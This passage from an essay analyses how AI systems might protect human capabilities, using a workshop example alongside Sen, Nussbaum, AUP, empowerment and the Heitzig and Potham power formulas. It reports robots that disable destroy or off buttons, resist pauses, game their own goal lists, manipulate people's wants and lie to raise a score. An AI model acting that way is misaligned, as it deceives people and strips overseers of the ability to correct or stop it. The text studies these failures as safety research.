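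Nussbaum argues for a list of central capabilities mainly because nobody can protect freedom in general. A society has to decide which freedoms are central, which are trivial and which are bad, and people's wants are a poor guide. Motorcyclists might pay a lot to ride without a helmet, while many citizens would pay little for the right to vote. Nussbaum still thinks justice requires the right to vote but not the right to ride without a helmet.

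Nussbaum reports that Sen answered her in a public discussion in 2001 by comparing freedom to male strength, which is good in itself even though men can use it to beat women. She replied that some freedoms, such as an employer's freedom to discriminate by race, are unjust in themselves. Ratti and Graves make a similar point about AI, using the example of the capability to become a hitman, which they think conflicts with human flourishing.

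The main objection to her list is that the people who must live under it may not have had a say in it, even if a philosopher has good arguments for its ten items. The list's abstract wording makes it easy to accept but also postpones many disagreements. Pottery, for example, could fall under imagination, play or work, or the robot could decide that Ben has enough scope for all three at the bench. Ratti and Graves, who adopt the list, concede that it isn't clear where the thresholds lie.

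### Sen's refusal to fix a list

In *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason*, Sen (2004) explained why he would not supply his own list of capabilities. People use capabilities for different purposes, such as measuring poverty or assessing human rights, and each purpose needs its own selection and weights. He thinks people have to choose these through public discussion, and that a "fixed and final" list could not reflect what they later come to understand.

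Sen does not object to lists of capabilities as such. In *Critiques and Debates*, Robeyns distinguishes the capability approach, which is a general framework, from the particular theories and measurements that people build with it. Only these theories and measurements require selecting capabilities. She traces Sen's wish to leave that selection to the people affected to his earlier work in social choice theory, which studies how groups can turn individual preferences into collective decisions.

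Nussbaum objects that public discussion can go badly wrong. Many traditions have treated women as second-class citizens and considered this just, so a discussion within such a tradition may leave women's most important capabilities off the list. She argues that letting each nation decide whether girls deserve an education would give in to the subjective preferences that Sen has criticized throughout his career.

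Another objection is that Sen's procedure isn't neutral either. Jansson (2016), in *Sen's Perfectionist 'Reason To Value'*, points out that Sen takes deliberation itself to be valuable, although that judgement didn't itself come from deliberation. If people need free speech and some education before they can deliberate properly, the procedure already assumes some of the items on a list.

In practice, Sen and Nussbaum disagree less than this suggests. Nussbaum leaves the details of her list to democratic debate, and she notes that Sen writes about health, education and political liberty as though they were not negotiable. They still disagree about what to do when a fair discussion leaves out something important. Nussbaum would say the participants had made a mistake, while Sen is much more reluctant to overrule them.

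### Criteria for making a list

Robeyns takes a position between the two. She doesn't think one list can serve every purpose, but she thinks people who select capabilities should tell others how they chose them. By the criteria she has proposed, they should state the list explicitly, defend it, and explain the method that produced it. The items should be as general or specific as the purpose requires. Anyone who plans to use the list for measurement or policy should first write down the ideal list, and only then cut it to what the available data and politics allow. The list should include everything important, and no item should be reducible to another.

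That last criterion covers both of the lists that led to Ben losing his kiln. The list without the kiln omits something important to a potter, and the list with four ways of using the bench arguably splits one goal into four. Drawing up the list in two stages is useful for AI too, since designers may be tempted to include only the goals that their model of the world represents well. If they write down the ideal list first, other people can see which goals they left out of the final one.

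These criteria have a weakness, because they require judgement at every step. Someone has to decide what is important and whether sanding reduces to "using the bench". Two groups could follow the criteria equally carefully and produce different lists, especially if different kinds of people take part. It is somewhat reassuring that Robeyns's list for studying gender inequality turned out quite similar to Nussbaum's. For policy work, *Critiques and Debates* mentions proposals to start from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which many governments have already endorsed.

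### Where an AI could get its goals

Designers of AI that protects what other agents can do could choose which goals count in several ways, most of which resemble a position in this dispute. Each method would leave different losses uncounted.

**Random reward functions.** AUP uses random goals only to detect that options have closed, so the goals don't have to matter in themselves. This differs from the capability debate, where nobody thinks that an arbitrary set of doings and beings is what matters. Random goals are likely to miss a narrow loss, such as losing access to one kiln.

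Measured losses also depend on how the designer divides the world into states. Suppose each state of the workshop gets a random value between 0 and 1, and a person goes to the best state she can reach. If the bench and the kiln count as one state each, losing the kiln reduces Ben's average result from 2/3 to 1/2. If the bench counts as four states, the same loss reduces it from 5/6 to 4/5, so the measured loss is a fifth as large.

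**Every reachable state.** Relative reachability keeps all states within reach, and Heitzig and Potham consider making every state a goal. This is close to the view Nussbaum attributes to Sen, that capabilities are instances of a general good called freedom. Counting every state includes the kiln without anyone having to think of it, but it also includes polluting the river, and trivial states can outweigh the important ones by sheer number. States that differ only in ways the robot's model doesn't record count as one, so the robot won't detect it if someone can no longer choose between them.

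**Goals learned from data.** Heitzig and Potham expect that designers could derive possible goals from what large language models have learned about the world and people in general. The robot would then need no data about any particular person's goals, which they hope will reduce the risk from mistaken models of what people want. But general data describe common goals better than rare ones. Suppose designers estimate from such data that people in workshops want the bench 60% of the time, the saw 20%, the press 15% and the kiln 5%. With these weights, P is −1.62 if the robot does nothing and −1.42 if it reassigns, so it reassigns. The weights would be the same even if Ben loved pottery, because the data are not about him.

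Sen and Nussbaum would further object that people who have adapted to deprivation seldom mention what they lack. Weights based on how strongly people want things could also rank riding without a helmet above voting.

A designer could instead give the robot a fixed list of capabilities to protect, such as Nussbaum's ten, which London and Heidari use in their conditions for beneficial AI. The robot would then protect the vote even among people who don't care about it, and it would get no credit for giving someone the ability to become a hitman. But it could take away anything not on the list, and much of what is on it, as long as everyone stayed above the threshold for each capability. Someone would also still have to translate items such as "imagination" into conditions that a robot can check, which would reopen most of the disputed choices.

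*Envisioning Communities* (Bondi, Xu and colleagues, 2021) applies Sen's answer to AI projects for social good. It argues that the communities a system will affect should say which capabilities it should serve, and should take part as partners throughout the project. It contrasts this with an earlier proposal on AI in health care, which used Nussbaum's list and did not ask patients what they wanted to be able to do. One example is the contact-tracing app, which can protect public health but threatens privacy. Whether such an app is worth having depends on which liberties people value most, and some groups stand to lose more than others.

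Bondi and colleagues acknowledge that communities contain conflicting viewpoints. A scoring formula would also give people reasons to argue for a list of goals that favours them. Ana would gain from splitting the uses of the bench into more goals, and Ben from splitting the uses of the kiln, and each could sincerely say that the distinctions matter. The list may omit the goals of anyone who wasn't consulted, such as an apprentice who joins next year.

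### Whether a complete list would be neutral

Heitzig and Potham hope to avoid most of these choices. Their robot is meant to protect people's ability to bring about any condition they might want, so nobody has to say which conditions are worth wanting. Whether a list of every possible goal favours none of them depends on what "every possible goal" means, and it could mean at least three things.

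The weakest axiom is coverage, which requires every state of the world to satisfy at least one goal on the list. A vague goal can meet this requirement. Suppose the list contains the bench, the saw, the press and "anything else", so that it covers every state. Using the kiln counts as "anything else", but so does going for a walk, so Ben can still attain that goal after he loses the kiln. P no longer includes Ben's loss, and is 0 if the robot does nothing and 0.42 if it reassigns.

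A stricter reading makes each state a separate goal. Heitzig and Potham suggest this in an appendix, because they recognize that a hand-made list can distort the score if some goals come in many more variations than others, or are much broader. It also makes the calculation easier. If every state records the history that led to it, the sum over goals becomes a rule that applies at each state in turn:

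$$2^{I(s)}=1+\gamma^{\zeta}\sum_{s'}\Pr(s'\mid s)^{\zeta}\,2^{I(s')}$$

Here I is individual power, and Pr(s′ | s) is the probability that the person reaches the next state s′ when she tries. The 1 stands for the present state, which she has already attained. The rest adds up what she could attain from each possible next state.

The designer no longer writes a list of goals, but she still decides what counts as a separate state. Suppose the bench has a lamp with four settings. If the robot's model records the setting, using the bench counts as four states, so the robot makes the reassignment and Ben loses his kiln. He keeps it if the model ignores the lamp, because using the bench then counts as only one state. The outcome for Ben therefore depends on how detailed the model is, which someone may have chosen to save computing time.

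The rule also brings back a flaw of empowerment. Heitzig and Potham prove that, for a single choice by a person who makes no mistakes, individual power is at least as high as empowerment if each outcome is a goal and ζ is 1. The hall described by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues shows why this is risky. The robot there can either connect seven useless switches or unlock four doors. Without discounting, and with the switches connected, the right-hand side is 1 when the person has no moves left, 1 + 8 × 1 = 9 with one move left, 73 with two and 585 with three. With the doors unlocked instead, it is 16 if we count her entry into a room as the end. Her individual power is therefore 9.2 bits with the switches and 4 bits with the doors, so the robot would connect the switches and leave her locked out of all four rooms.

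The most complete list of goals would include every set of states. "The kiln or the saw" would then be a goal, and a person could attain it if she could use either machine. The workshop has 15 such sets. Ana and Ben can each attain 12 of them now, and after the reassignment Ana could attain all 15 and Ben 8. P is 2.58 if the robot does nothing and 2.38 if it reassigns, so the robot does nothing and Ben keeps his kiln. This would be true however finely the designer divided the bench.

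This solves the problem in the workshop but creates another for people with many options. Someone with one option can attain half of all the sets, and someone with ten can attain 99.9% of them. If a robot cut a person's options from a thousand to ten, her individual power would fall by only about 0.0014 bits. Using a list of every set therefore means giving almost no value to options beyond the first few, which is a substantial view about how much choice people need.

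With a complete list, a designer can avoid judging particular goals, but she still has to decide how much each part of life counts. One partial remedy is to merge goals that differ only in name. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues group goals that a person would pursue in exactly the same way. They use the groups to analyse what an observer can learn about that person's goal, but a designer could also count each group once. In their random environments, a third of the states had at least two goals that called for the same action. Merging would remove four names for the same use of the bench. It would not remove the four lamp settings, because a person acts differently to choose each one, however little anyone cares about the difference.

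As with uncertain tastes, a robot could repeat the calculation with several reasonable lists of goals. The lists for the workshop give different answers, so the robot would have to ask Ana and Ben.

### When the AI can influence the list

So far the robot has taken its list of possible goals as given. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warned in November 2026 that a robot maximizing capability could game the choice of this list, which they call the "goal family". They announced a companion paper on the problem and on a repair to the system's architecture. That paper does not seem to have appeared by early December 2026, so it is too early to say whether the repair works.

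Given the formula, this could happen in several ways, most simply if the robot adds easy goals to its own list. Suppose it adds a thousand goals that are always satisfied, such as "the workshop has a floor". P rises from 0 to about 9 bits, although nobody can do anything new. The additions also destroy the protection for people with few options. Ben now appears to have 1,002 attainable goals, and losing the kiln leaves him with 1,001. Because his loss looks tiny, the robot would then reassign the machines.

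A robot could also raise P by changing the world without changing the list of goals. If every state counts as a goal, adding a four-setting lamp to the bench raises P from 0 to 1.32. The robot would therefore have a strong reason to install lamps, dials and switches everywhere, and little reason to do the harder work of giving people options they care about.

If the weights come from data on what people want, the robot can gain by changing what they want. Suppose it persuades people to want the bench 90% of the time, the saw 5%, the press 3% and the kiln 2%. P then rises from −1.62 to −1.12 without any change to the machines. Reassigning the machines instead would only bring P to −1.42 and would take much more effort. An unweighted list doesn't create this incentive to change people's wants, which is an advantage of Heitzig and Potham's decision not to track what people actually want.

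Heitzig and Potham discuss a related problem with the robot's model of the world, where some predictions are performative, meaning that acting on them changes what they predict. They suggest that counterfactual questions might help. For goals, this would mean asking what people would have wanted without the robot's influence. This test is sensible, but nobody can observe the answer, and the answer becomes harder to estimate the longer people live with the robot.

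Designers could instead freeze the list before the robot starts work and prevent the robot from changing it. This would stop the robot from adding easy goals, but if the frozen list omits the kiln, the robot would not be penalized for scrapping it to make room for timber. Sen's objection to a final list also applies, because a frozen list won't include the loom Ben will need if he takes up weaving next year. People therefore need to be able to revise the list, and a robot that talks to them every day will have opportunities to influence what they add.

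## Turning the score into decisions

Even if Ana and Ben agreed on a list of goals, the robot would still need a rule for acting on the score. A designer can use the score as a penalty, so the robot loses points for changing what people can do while it does some other task. She can use it as a floor, which rules out actions that leave someone able to do too little. Or she can make maximizing the score the robot's only task.

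These rules can lead to different behaviour in the same situation. Suppose Ana plans to change the lock on the kiln at noon, so that only she can use it. A robot that maximizes aggregate power has a reason to stop her, because P would drop from 0 to −0.58. A floor requires the robot to stop her only if losing the kiln would take Ben below the minimum. With a penalty, whether the robot has a reason to stop her depends on what the designer compares the outcome with.

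### Choosing a baseline

That comparison is the baseline. Designers have mostly considered three baselines: the robot's starting state, the state that would have followed if it had done nothing from the start, and the state that would follow if it did nothing at the present step. The table shows which changes the robot would be penalized for under each one if the penalty counted every change in Ben's access to the kiln.

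| What happens | Starting state | Nothing from the start | Nothing at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot does nothing, Ana locks Ben out | penalty | no penalty | no penalty |
| Robot stops Ana | no penalty | penalty for as long as Ben keeps the kiln | one penalty, when it stops her |
| Ana locks Ben out because the robot suggested it that morning | penalty | penalty | one penalty, in the morning |

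If the baseline is the starting state, the robot is penalized for changes no matter who causes them. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry diner. The robot could reach its goal just as quickly without touching the dish. But the starting state could not be restored once the diner had eaten the dish, so a robot with a relative reachability or attainable utility penalty took the dish off the belt. The penalty treats stopping the diner, which is plainly wrong, the same as stopping Ana, which may be right.

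In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) preferred to compare with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing from the start. They argued that this default outcome may be bad, but the robot doesn't cause it. They defined interference as departing from the default course for any purpose other than the robot's task, so saving Ben's kiln counts as interference.

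This baseline can lead a robot to undo what it was rewarded for. In another simulation, a robot earned a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it fell and broke. The vase would have broken without the robot, so an intact vase counted as a change, and the robot put it back on the belt after collecting the reward. Likewise, a robot rewarded for stopping Ana at noon could hand her the new lock at 12:01.

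Turner and colleagues introduced the step-by-step baseline to prevent this. It penalizes each action only once, so the robot gains nothing by undoing its work. But the robot also has no reason to undo its mistakes. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, a robot opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the robot closes the door. The robot is penalized for the vase when it opens the door. After that, the vase would break if the robot did nothing, so the robot gains nothing by closing the door. In the workshop, a robot that suggested the new lock to Ana in the morning would have no reason to change her mind before noon.

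In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) concluded that none of these baselines is satisfactory. A robot should undo the effects of how it carried out its task, such as the open door, but not the effects the task was meant to achieve, such as the rescued vase. They suggested telling the two kinds of effect apart with a causal model of what follows from completing the task, though this is hard to apply to tasks without a clear end.

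They also pointed out that doing nothing can be disastrous. If an AI driving on a motorway does nothing, it crashes, and almost any action looks harmless by comparison. The same goes for a robot in charge of a hot kiln.

This work comes from small simulated worlds. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers working on language-model agents have mostly looked for unrequested changes when evaluating a system. In one method, the agent uses a language model's simulation of real tools, so its mistakes have no consequences.

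### Penalizing gains as well as losses

AUP penalizes every change in ability, up or down. If a designer applied that rule to people's abilities, giving Ana access to the saw and the press without affecting Ben's access would change two capabilities, while taking the kiln from Ben would change only one. The robot's penalty would be twice as large for the helpful action as for the harmful one. Lindner and colleagues raise the same objection using the example of a chemical plant whose AI finds a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air. The AI ought to use this method, but a penalty on all impact would discourage it.

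Turner and colleagues had a good reason to penalize gains: they wanted to keep the AI from resisting correction. Suppose an AI predicts that its designers will switch it off if it does nothing. Hiding from them would leave it better able to pursue its auxiliary goals than it would be in the baseline, and a penalty on losses alone wouldn't count this gain. In experiments by Krakovna and colleagues where the baseline was doing nothing from the start, agents with a relative reachability or attainable utility penalty disabled their off-switch when the penalty counted only losses, but not when it also counted gains.

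But this is a reason to penalize gains in the AI's abilities, not in people's. A designer who measures both could penalize the robot for increasing its own abilities and for reducing anyone else's. The robot would then face no penalty for teaching Ana to use the saw, but it would face one for taking Ben's key.

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, proposed a rule that counts only losses to others. When the robot finishes its task in state s′, it receives, on top of its ordinary reward, a multiple of

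$$\sum_V \Pr(V)\,\min\big(V(s'),\,V(s_0)\big)$$

Each V measures how well somebody could do from a given state, Pr(V) is its probability, and s<sub>0</sub> is the starting state. The sum falls if people end up worse off than they started and stays the same if they end up better off.

They compared this rule with two others in a world where an agent plays with a doll and then leaves it for whoever comes next. An agent that maximized the average left the doll near most of the others. An agent that maximized the worst case left it where the longest walk to it was as short as possible. The agent that counted only losses put it back where it found it, because moving it would have made things worse for one of the others.

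A robot that counts only losses has no reason to help anybody, and it may give Ana any number of machines as long as Ben loses nothing. If V is the number of machines Ben can use, the robot can also swap his kiln for the saw without a penalty, because the total stays the same.

An agent that weighs others' losses against its own gains will also still cause a loss if it gains enough. In another experiment, two agents needed the same key to make a box. An agent that cared only about itself walked off with the key and scored −24, while the other agent was stuck and scored −123. Returning the key would have lowered the first agent's score by 1 point and raised the second's by 90, so the first agent returned it once it gave the other's points more than 1/90 of the weight of its own. If the designer sets the weight lower than that, the agent keeps the key. A high weight on one person can also harm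 a third person. In another example, an agent that cared ten times as much about a neighbour's garden as about itself built a fence, which forced somebody else to take a longer route.

### Floors

A floor rules out some losses no matter how much the AI would gain by causing them. Lindner and colleagues note that a penalty can have the same effect if its weight is exactly right, but the right weight depends on how much the AI stands to gain. A penalty of 10 for taking Ben's kiln stops a robot that would gain 5 by taking it, but not one that would gain 20. Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, proved more generally that a fixed penalty works only if the AI's own rewards are bounded and the penalty is large enough. A veto works however large the reward is, but multiplying the reward by a score for how acceptable the action is fails, because a large enough reward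 can offset a low score.

The designer still has to set the minimum. If she forbids the robot to leave anyone worse off than some baseline, she faces the problems with baselines, and the robot may ignore people who were badly off to begin with. Nussbaum's thresholds are fixed levels, so a robot held to them would have to do more, including helping anyone who starts below one.

Floors also suit some capabilities better than others. A general ban on irreversible change would forbid breaking an egg, but Nussbaum's thresholds would not, because a broken egg takes nobody below a decent minimum of health or education. It seems sensible to set floors under a short list of central capabilities and use a penalty for everything else. The designer would also have to decide how much risk is acceptable, because almost any action has a tiny chance of leaving someone below a threshold, and a floor that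 allowed no risk would forbid almost everything.

### When no action meets every floor

A robot can't escape what Nussbaum calls a tragic choice by refusing to act, because doing nothing is one of the options and may be the worst.

Balogh's system handles this case by scoring each action from 0 to 1 on how acceptable it is to each person affected, and counting only the lowest score. If any action scores at least 0.5, the system may choose only among those that do. If none does, it may choose only among the actions with the highest score. It then picks the remaining action that gives it the most reward.

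The scores account for an action's later effects as well as its immediate ones. In Balogh's simulated world, people ask for water and the system must serve them within two steps. If the water is poisoned, handing it over scores 0 and replacing it scores 1. Doing other work causes no immediate harm, but it scores only 0.2 because it leaves too little time to replace the water and serve it. Networks protected in this way caused no avoidable harm in 486 test episodes, but the world was very small and someone had defined every harm beforehand.

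Looking ahead matters because many tragic choices could have been avoided earlier. A robot that counts future shortfalls will replace the water while there is still time.

The rule for unavoidable shortfalls is less convincing. If one action leaves a single person at 0.30 and another leaves a hundred people at 0.31 each, the system must choose the second. This gives absolute priority to the worst-off, which has well-known problems. The rule also permits the least bad action without requiring anything further for the people it fails. Besides looking for a way to avoid the shortfall, as Nussbaum would want, the robot could tell those people that it has failed them and prefer shortfalls that it can later repair.

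### Power over time and under risk

Heitzig and Potham study the remaining use of the score, in which the robot has no task except to increase human power. Aggregate power, P, describes a single moment, so they combine its values over the future into long-term power, L:

$$L=-\log_2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\Big(\sum_{u\ge t}\gamma^{\,u-t}\;2^{-\eta P_u}\Big)^{\rho}\right]$$

Here P<sub>u</sub> is aggregate power at time u, t is the present, and γ is the robot's own discount factor. The formula has the same form as the one for P, but it aggregates over moments instead of people. The parameter η (eta) sets the penalty for uneven power over time, and ρ (rho) sets the penalty for risk.

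These examples use η = 1 and no discounting, with ρ = 1 unless stated otherwise. Two days with P at 0 give a sum of 2, so L is −1. A day at 1 followed by a day at −1 has the same average P but gives a sum of 2.5, so L is −1.32. Risk also lowers L. If the sum is certain to be 1, L is 0. If it is equally likely to be 0.5 (one bit better) or 2 (one bit worse), L is −0.32, or −1.09 when ρ is 2.

Heitzig and Potham proved that their axioms allow three ways of combining moments and three ways of combining uncertain futures, including neutral ones. They chose the versions averse to unevenness and risk, but the axioms don't require a designer to do so.

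Every additional moment adds to the sum in the formula and so lowers L, much as every newcomer lowers P. If some futures in the robot's model end sooner than others, this gives the robot a reason to bring the end forward. The designer can prevent this by making all futures equally long and counting the time after a disaster as time in which people have no power.

L can also serve as a floor. Heitzig and Potham sketch one version in which the robot may take an action if it expects long-term power to be at least as good as if today's aggregate power continued forever. The robot would serve its user within that limit. But the floor applies to everyone's combined power, so Ben could lose a lot of power if others gained enough. Heitzig and Potham also warn that sometimes no action would satisfy such a constraint.

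### Why the robot does not maximize fully

Heitzig and Potham's robot maximizes only softly, because full maximization would exploit errors in its model and the score almost certainly misses some subtle aspects of power. Better actions are more likely, but not certain:

$$\Pr(\text{action } a)\ \propto\ 2^{\,\beta_r Q(a)}$$

Q is the long-term power the robot expects after the action, and β<sub>r</sub> sets how strongly the robot favours high scores. With β<sub>r</sub> at 5, the value used in a 2025 simulation, a one-bit advantage makes an action 32 times as likely.

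In the workshop, this caution leaves Ben at risk. Reassigning the machines lowers P by 0.32. If the robot looks only one day ahead and β<sub>r</sub> is 5, it has about a 75% chance of leaving the machines alone and about a 25% chance of taking Ben's kiln. If it faces the same choice every morning and can't reverse the change, Ben has only about a 6% chance of still having the kiln after ten mornings. A higher β<sub>r</sub> would protect him better but would also make the robot exploit its own errors more. A floor that removed "reassign" from the options beforehand would protect him without that drawback.

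### Behaviour derived from small models

Heitzig and Potham mathematically derived four kinds of behaviour from models with one person and one robot, though parts of the derivations rely on approximations or numerical solutions.

The robot offers a limited menu. For a person who chooses with reliability β, the best number of options is

$$k\approx\frac{e^{\beta}-1}{\zeta-1}$$

With ζ at 2, this gives the figures already mentioned, such as 19 options when β is 3. A person with 19 options would get the one she wanted only 53% of the time, though Heitzig and Potham say the robot will avoid overwhelming people. With ten options she would succeed 69% of the time, and her power would drop only from 2.40 bits to 2.25. Many people would prefer fewer options, and a designer could reduce the number by raising ζ.

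The robot sometimes asks the person to confirm an order. If she makes mistakes in 10% of her replies, it asks once. (In Heitzig and Potham's 2025 version, it asked twice.) With the same discounting as before, it should obey at once if she makes mistakes 1% of the time and ask twice at 30%. At 48% it should go back to asking once, because she would so often fail to confirm an order she meant. In this model, the robot cares only about her power at the next step.

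The robot makes binding commitments. Suppose Ben can press one of two unlabelled buttons to have the robot open either the kiln or the saw for him. He picks the right one half the time, so his power is −1 bit. If the robot labels the buttons and binds itself to the labels, his power is 1 bit. Heitzig and Potham proved that committing to what it would have done anyway never lowers the robot's score and usually raises it. The proof assumes that the person is perfectly rational and that the robot fully maximizes its score, though they advise against building such a robot.

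Finally, the robot usually lets people pause it but not destroy it. In this model, a person has x bits of power without the robot's help and y bits with it, and the robot can disable its pause and destroy buttons. A working button adds to her power because she can choose whether to press it, but if she does, she loses the robot's help. For most settings, the robot disables the destroy button because that loss would be permanent. It leaves the pause button working unless it expects too many pauses or judges its help too valuable to interrupt.

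In their simulation, the robot raises a person's power from 90 bits to 100, and it accepts the pause button if it expects to spend less than about one step in eleven paused. That figure looks too generous. The proof uses y raised to a negative power where the definition of L calls for 2 raised to the power −y. With the definition, and with ξ, η and ρ at 1, the robot prefers a working pause button to none only if the share of time it expects to spend paused, p, satisfies

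$$p<\frac{1}{\gamma\,(2^{\,y-x}-1)}$$

With γ at 0.99, a robot that adds one bit to a person's power always accepts the button. A robot that adds two bits accepts it if it expects to be paused less than about a third of the time. A robot that adds ten bits accepts it only if it expects to be paused for less than about one step in a thousand.

So the more helpful the robot thinks it is, the less it tolerates pauses. This is worrying because people are most likely to want to stop a robot when its judgement has gone wrong, and it may also be wrong about how helpful it is. A robot that maximizes human power has a motive to resist shutdown so that it can keep helping people, but other objectives can also lead a robot to resist. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) proved that in a range of environments most reward functions have an optimal policy that avoids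 deactivation.

### Predictions without proofs

Heitzig and Potham offer other predictions as hypotheses, without formal analysis. They expect the robot to follow social norms, because people plan assuming that others will follow those norms. They expect it to give someone a dangerous tool only if it believes that person will most probably not hurt herself. They also list some outcomes that people might not welcome.

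One risk is that the robot might give people false beliefs about each other. Suppose Ana and Ben both leave the shared bench in a mess, so that neither can use it properly. The robot could tell each of them that the other refuses to lend tools to anyone who doesn't tidy up. This would be false, but both would start tidying and be more able to use the bench. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalizing any gap between what people believe about others and what the robot predicts, which would discourage the robot from lying and encourage it to share what it knows.

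The robot might also gain more power than it gives. This doesn't affect L or P unless people end up with less power. Heitzig and Potham think it is debatable whether this is a problem while people are gaining power too. It is more worrying if the robot also disables its destroy button, because people then depend on the robot to keep using its power well. A penalty on the robot's own gains, like the one in AUP, would address this directly.

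The robot might also redistribute power between people or between periods. Suppose P will be 3 today and −1 tomorrow. With η and ρ at 1 and no discounting, L is −1.09. If the robot lowered today's P to 0 in order to raise tomorrow's to 0, L would rise to −1. The robot would therefore remove three bits of power today to add one tomorrow.

Heitzig and Potham say it isn't clear that these outcomes are undesirable, since the robot causes them only when they increase aggregate human power as measured by L. But part of the dispute is whether L measures the right thing. The score goes up when Ben can use a tidy bench, and it doesn't take into account that he was lied to.

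### Depending on the robot

A robot can also raise people's power by making itself indispensable. If it fires a pot whenever Ben asks, his capability to have a fired pot is 1, and stays at 1 even after he forgets how to fire one himself. His capability drops only if the robot breaks down, so a robot that never expects to break down has no reason to help him keep the skill.

Heitzig and Potham's remedy is to make the robot assume that it may stop working at any step. Suppose Ben can always use the bench. If the robot fires his pots for him, he can be sure of reaching two goals while it works, but only one if it breaks down. If it teaches him to use the kiln, he succeeds with the kiln 96% of the time, whether or not the robot is working. With ζ at 2 and ξ at 1, Ben adds 0.5 to the sum behind P when the robot fires his pots, 1 if it has broken down without teaching him, and 0.52 either way if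 it has taught him. A lower sum is better, so a robot that is sure it will keep working fires the pots. With η and ρ at 1, a robot teaches him if it sees more than about a 4% chance that it will have broken down by the time Ben needs the kiln.

They suggest that the assumed chance of failure at each step should exceed 1 − γ, where γ is the robot's discount factor. With γ at 0.99, that means more than 1% per step, which may be far higher than the real rate. The designer would deliberately give the robot a false belief to make it behave better, but that belief would also affect its other decisions. For example, the robot might put off a useful project that would need its help for years.

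In a stronger version, the robot assumes that it may become corrupted and start minimizing human power. Heitzig and Potham show how to calculate this when ρ is 1, but they haven't proved what behaviour would follow. Such a robot should at least assign some value to a working destroy button, because people could use it to stop the damage. The model in which the robot disables that button leaves out the possibility of corruption.

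## Experiments with assistants trained to widen human options

Heitzig and Potham's predictions about buttons and menus come from calculations about an imagined person. Since 2020, several groups have trained assistants to increase what someone else can do, and two have tested their assistants on real people. Exact calculation is practical only in very small worlds, so most of these experiments also test a stand-in for the quantity the researchers cared about.

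### Moving blocks and landing a spacecraft

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, added a person's empowerment to an assistant's ordinary reward:

$$R = R_{\text{original}} + c\cdot \text{empowerment of the person}$$

The original reward covers matters such as avoiding collisions, and c sets the weight of the addition.

Their first test took place in a grid. A simulated person headed for a goal, but blocks too heavy for her to move stood in the way. The assistant could move the blocks and see where she was, but it didn't know her goal. It estimated her empowerment by simulating 1,000 sequences of moves and taking the logarithm of the number of different results. The researchers compared it with assistants that tried to infer her goal from her movements. The table covers 100 trials in which she began at the centre with a block on each side.

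| Assistant | She reached her goal | Average steps when she did |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | 100% | 1.9 |
| Infers it from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 2.6 |
| Infers it from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Treats every square as a candidate | 50% | 2.3 |
| Maximizes her empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

Goal inference failed when the assistant pushed a block onto the square the human wanted. She then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new evidence about her goal, so both stayed stuck. The empowerment assistant avoided this mistake because it did not guess her goal, but it took longer. Its advantage also depended on the layout. When the human began in a corner, every version of goal inference succeeded at least 90% of the time.

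The second test used Lunar Lander, a difficult computer game in which the player fires three engines to land a craft between two flags. A copilot program received data on the craft's motion and the player's last twenty commands, but not on the flags' location. It could override a command that it rated much worse than the best one available. Du and colleagues trained two versions of the copilot. Both received a reward for successful landings, and one also received an empowerment bonus.

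Computing empowerment itself would have taken too long during play, so the copilot simulated ten random flights from the current state and used the variance of their end points instead. Variance is a loose substitute because it can be higher when there are fewer options. For example, two end points ten metres apart have a variance of 25, while five spaced evenly over eight metres have a variance of only 8. Unpredictable gusts of wind would also raise the variance without giving anyone more control. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their substitute assumes the same amount of noise everywhere.

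Twenty people played fifty games with each copilot, in balanced order. They landed successfully 17% of the time with the ordinary copilot and 33% with the one that had the bonus. They also agreed more strongly that the copilot with the bonus made parts of the task easier. They rated their feeling of control at 4.7 out of 7 on average with the bonus and 3.6 without it, but the difference was not significant once the researchers corrected for the number of questions. The study is therefore better evidence that the bonus helped people land than that it made them feel more in control.

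When the bonus had too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and made the craft hover. A hovering craft can still go almost anywhere, but the player wanted to land. Because the measure applied to a craft that the player and the copilot steered together, the copilot could also raise it without giving the player more control.

### Counting choices and measuring actual influence

Franzmeyer and colleagues (2022) trained an assistant to increase the number of choices open to another agent. According to Yang and colleagues, this number is simpler to compute than empowerment because it depends only on the other agent's states, not on its actions. But they warn that relative reachability and AUP, which are based on which states are accessible, can miss a loss of influence. A person may still end up in all the same places, but only because somebody else takes her there. This problem seems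 to apply to counting choices too.

In *Learning to Assist Humans Without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) used effective empowerment, the variant based on how a person actually acts. A neural network can estimate it by contrastive learning, in which the network is trained to distinguish matching pairs, such as an action and a state that followed it, from mismatched ones. The experiments used simulated people in simple grids and worlds like video games. Yang and colleagues later applied effective empowerment to bystanders.

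Effective empowerment is easier to learn, but it loses part of the distinction between a capability and a functioning. Suppose Ben uses the bench and the kiln equally often. His choice of machine then carries 1 bit of information. If he uses the bench nine days in ten, his choice carries 0.47 bits, and if he always uses the bench, it carries none, whether or not the kiln is open to him. A workshop robot that maximized this quantity would have no reason to keep the kiln available to someone who never uses it.

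All of these assistants served one person at a time. In grid experiments, Yang and colleagues found that such assistants often reduce a bystander's influence.

### A key, a door and a robot that steps aside

In 2025 Heitzig and Potham tested their objective in a small grid, where a locked door stood between a simulated person and the square she wanted to reach. She couldn't open the door, but a robot could if it first fetched a key. The robot didn't know her goal, and every open square counted as a possible goal.

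The robot first worked out how she would pursue each possible goal, assuming that she expected the worst from any action the robot had not ruled out. It then learned its own policy by trial and error, rewarded only for her individual power. In all five training runs, it picked up the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way.

The last step matters because the robot takes up a square, so she can't go through the open door while the robot is standing in it. If she could reach four squares before the robot moved and sixteen afterwards, her power would rise by 2 bits without discounting.

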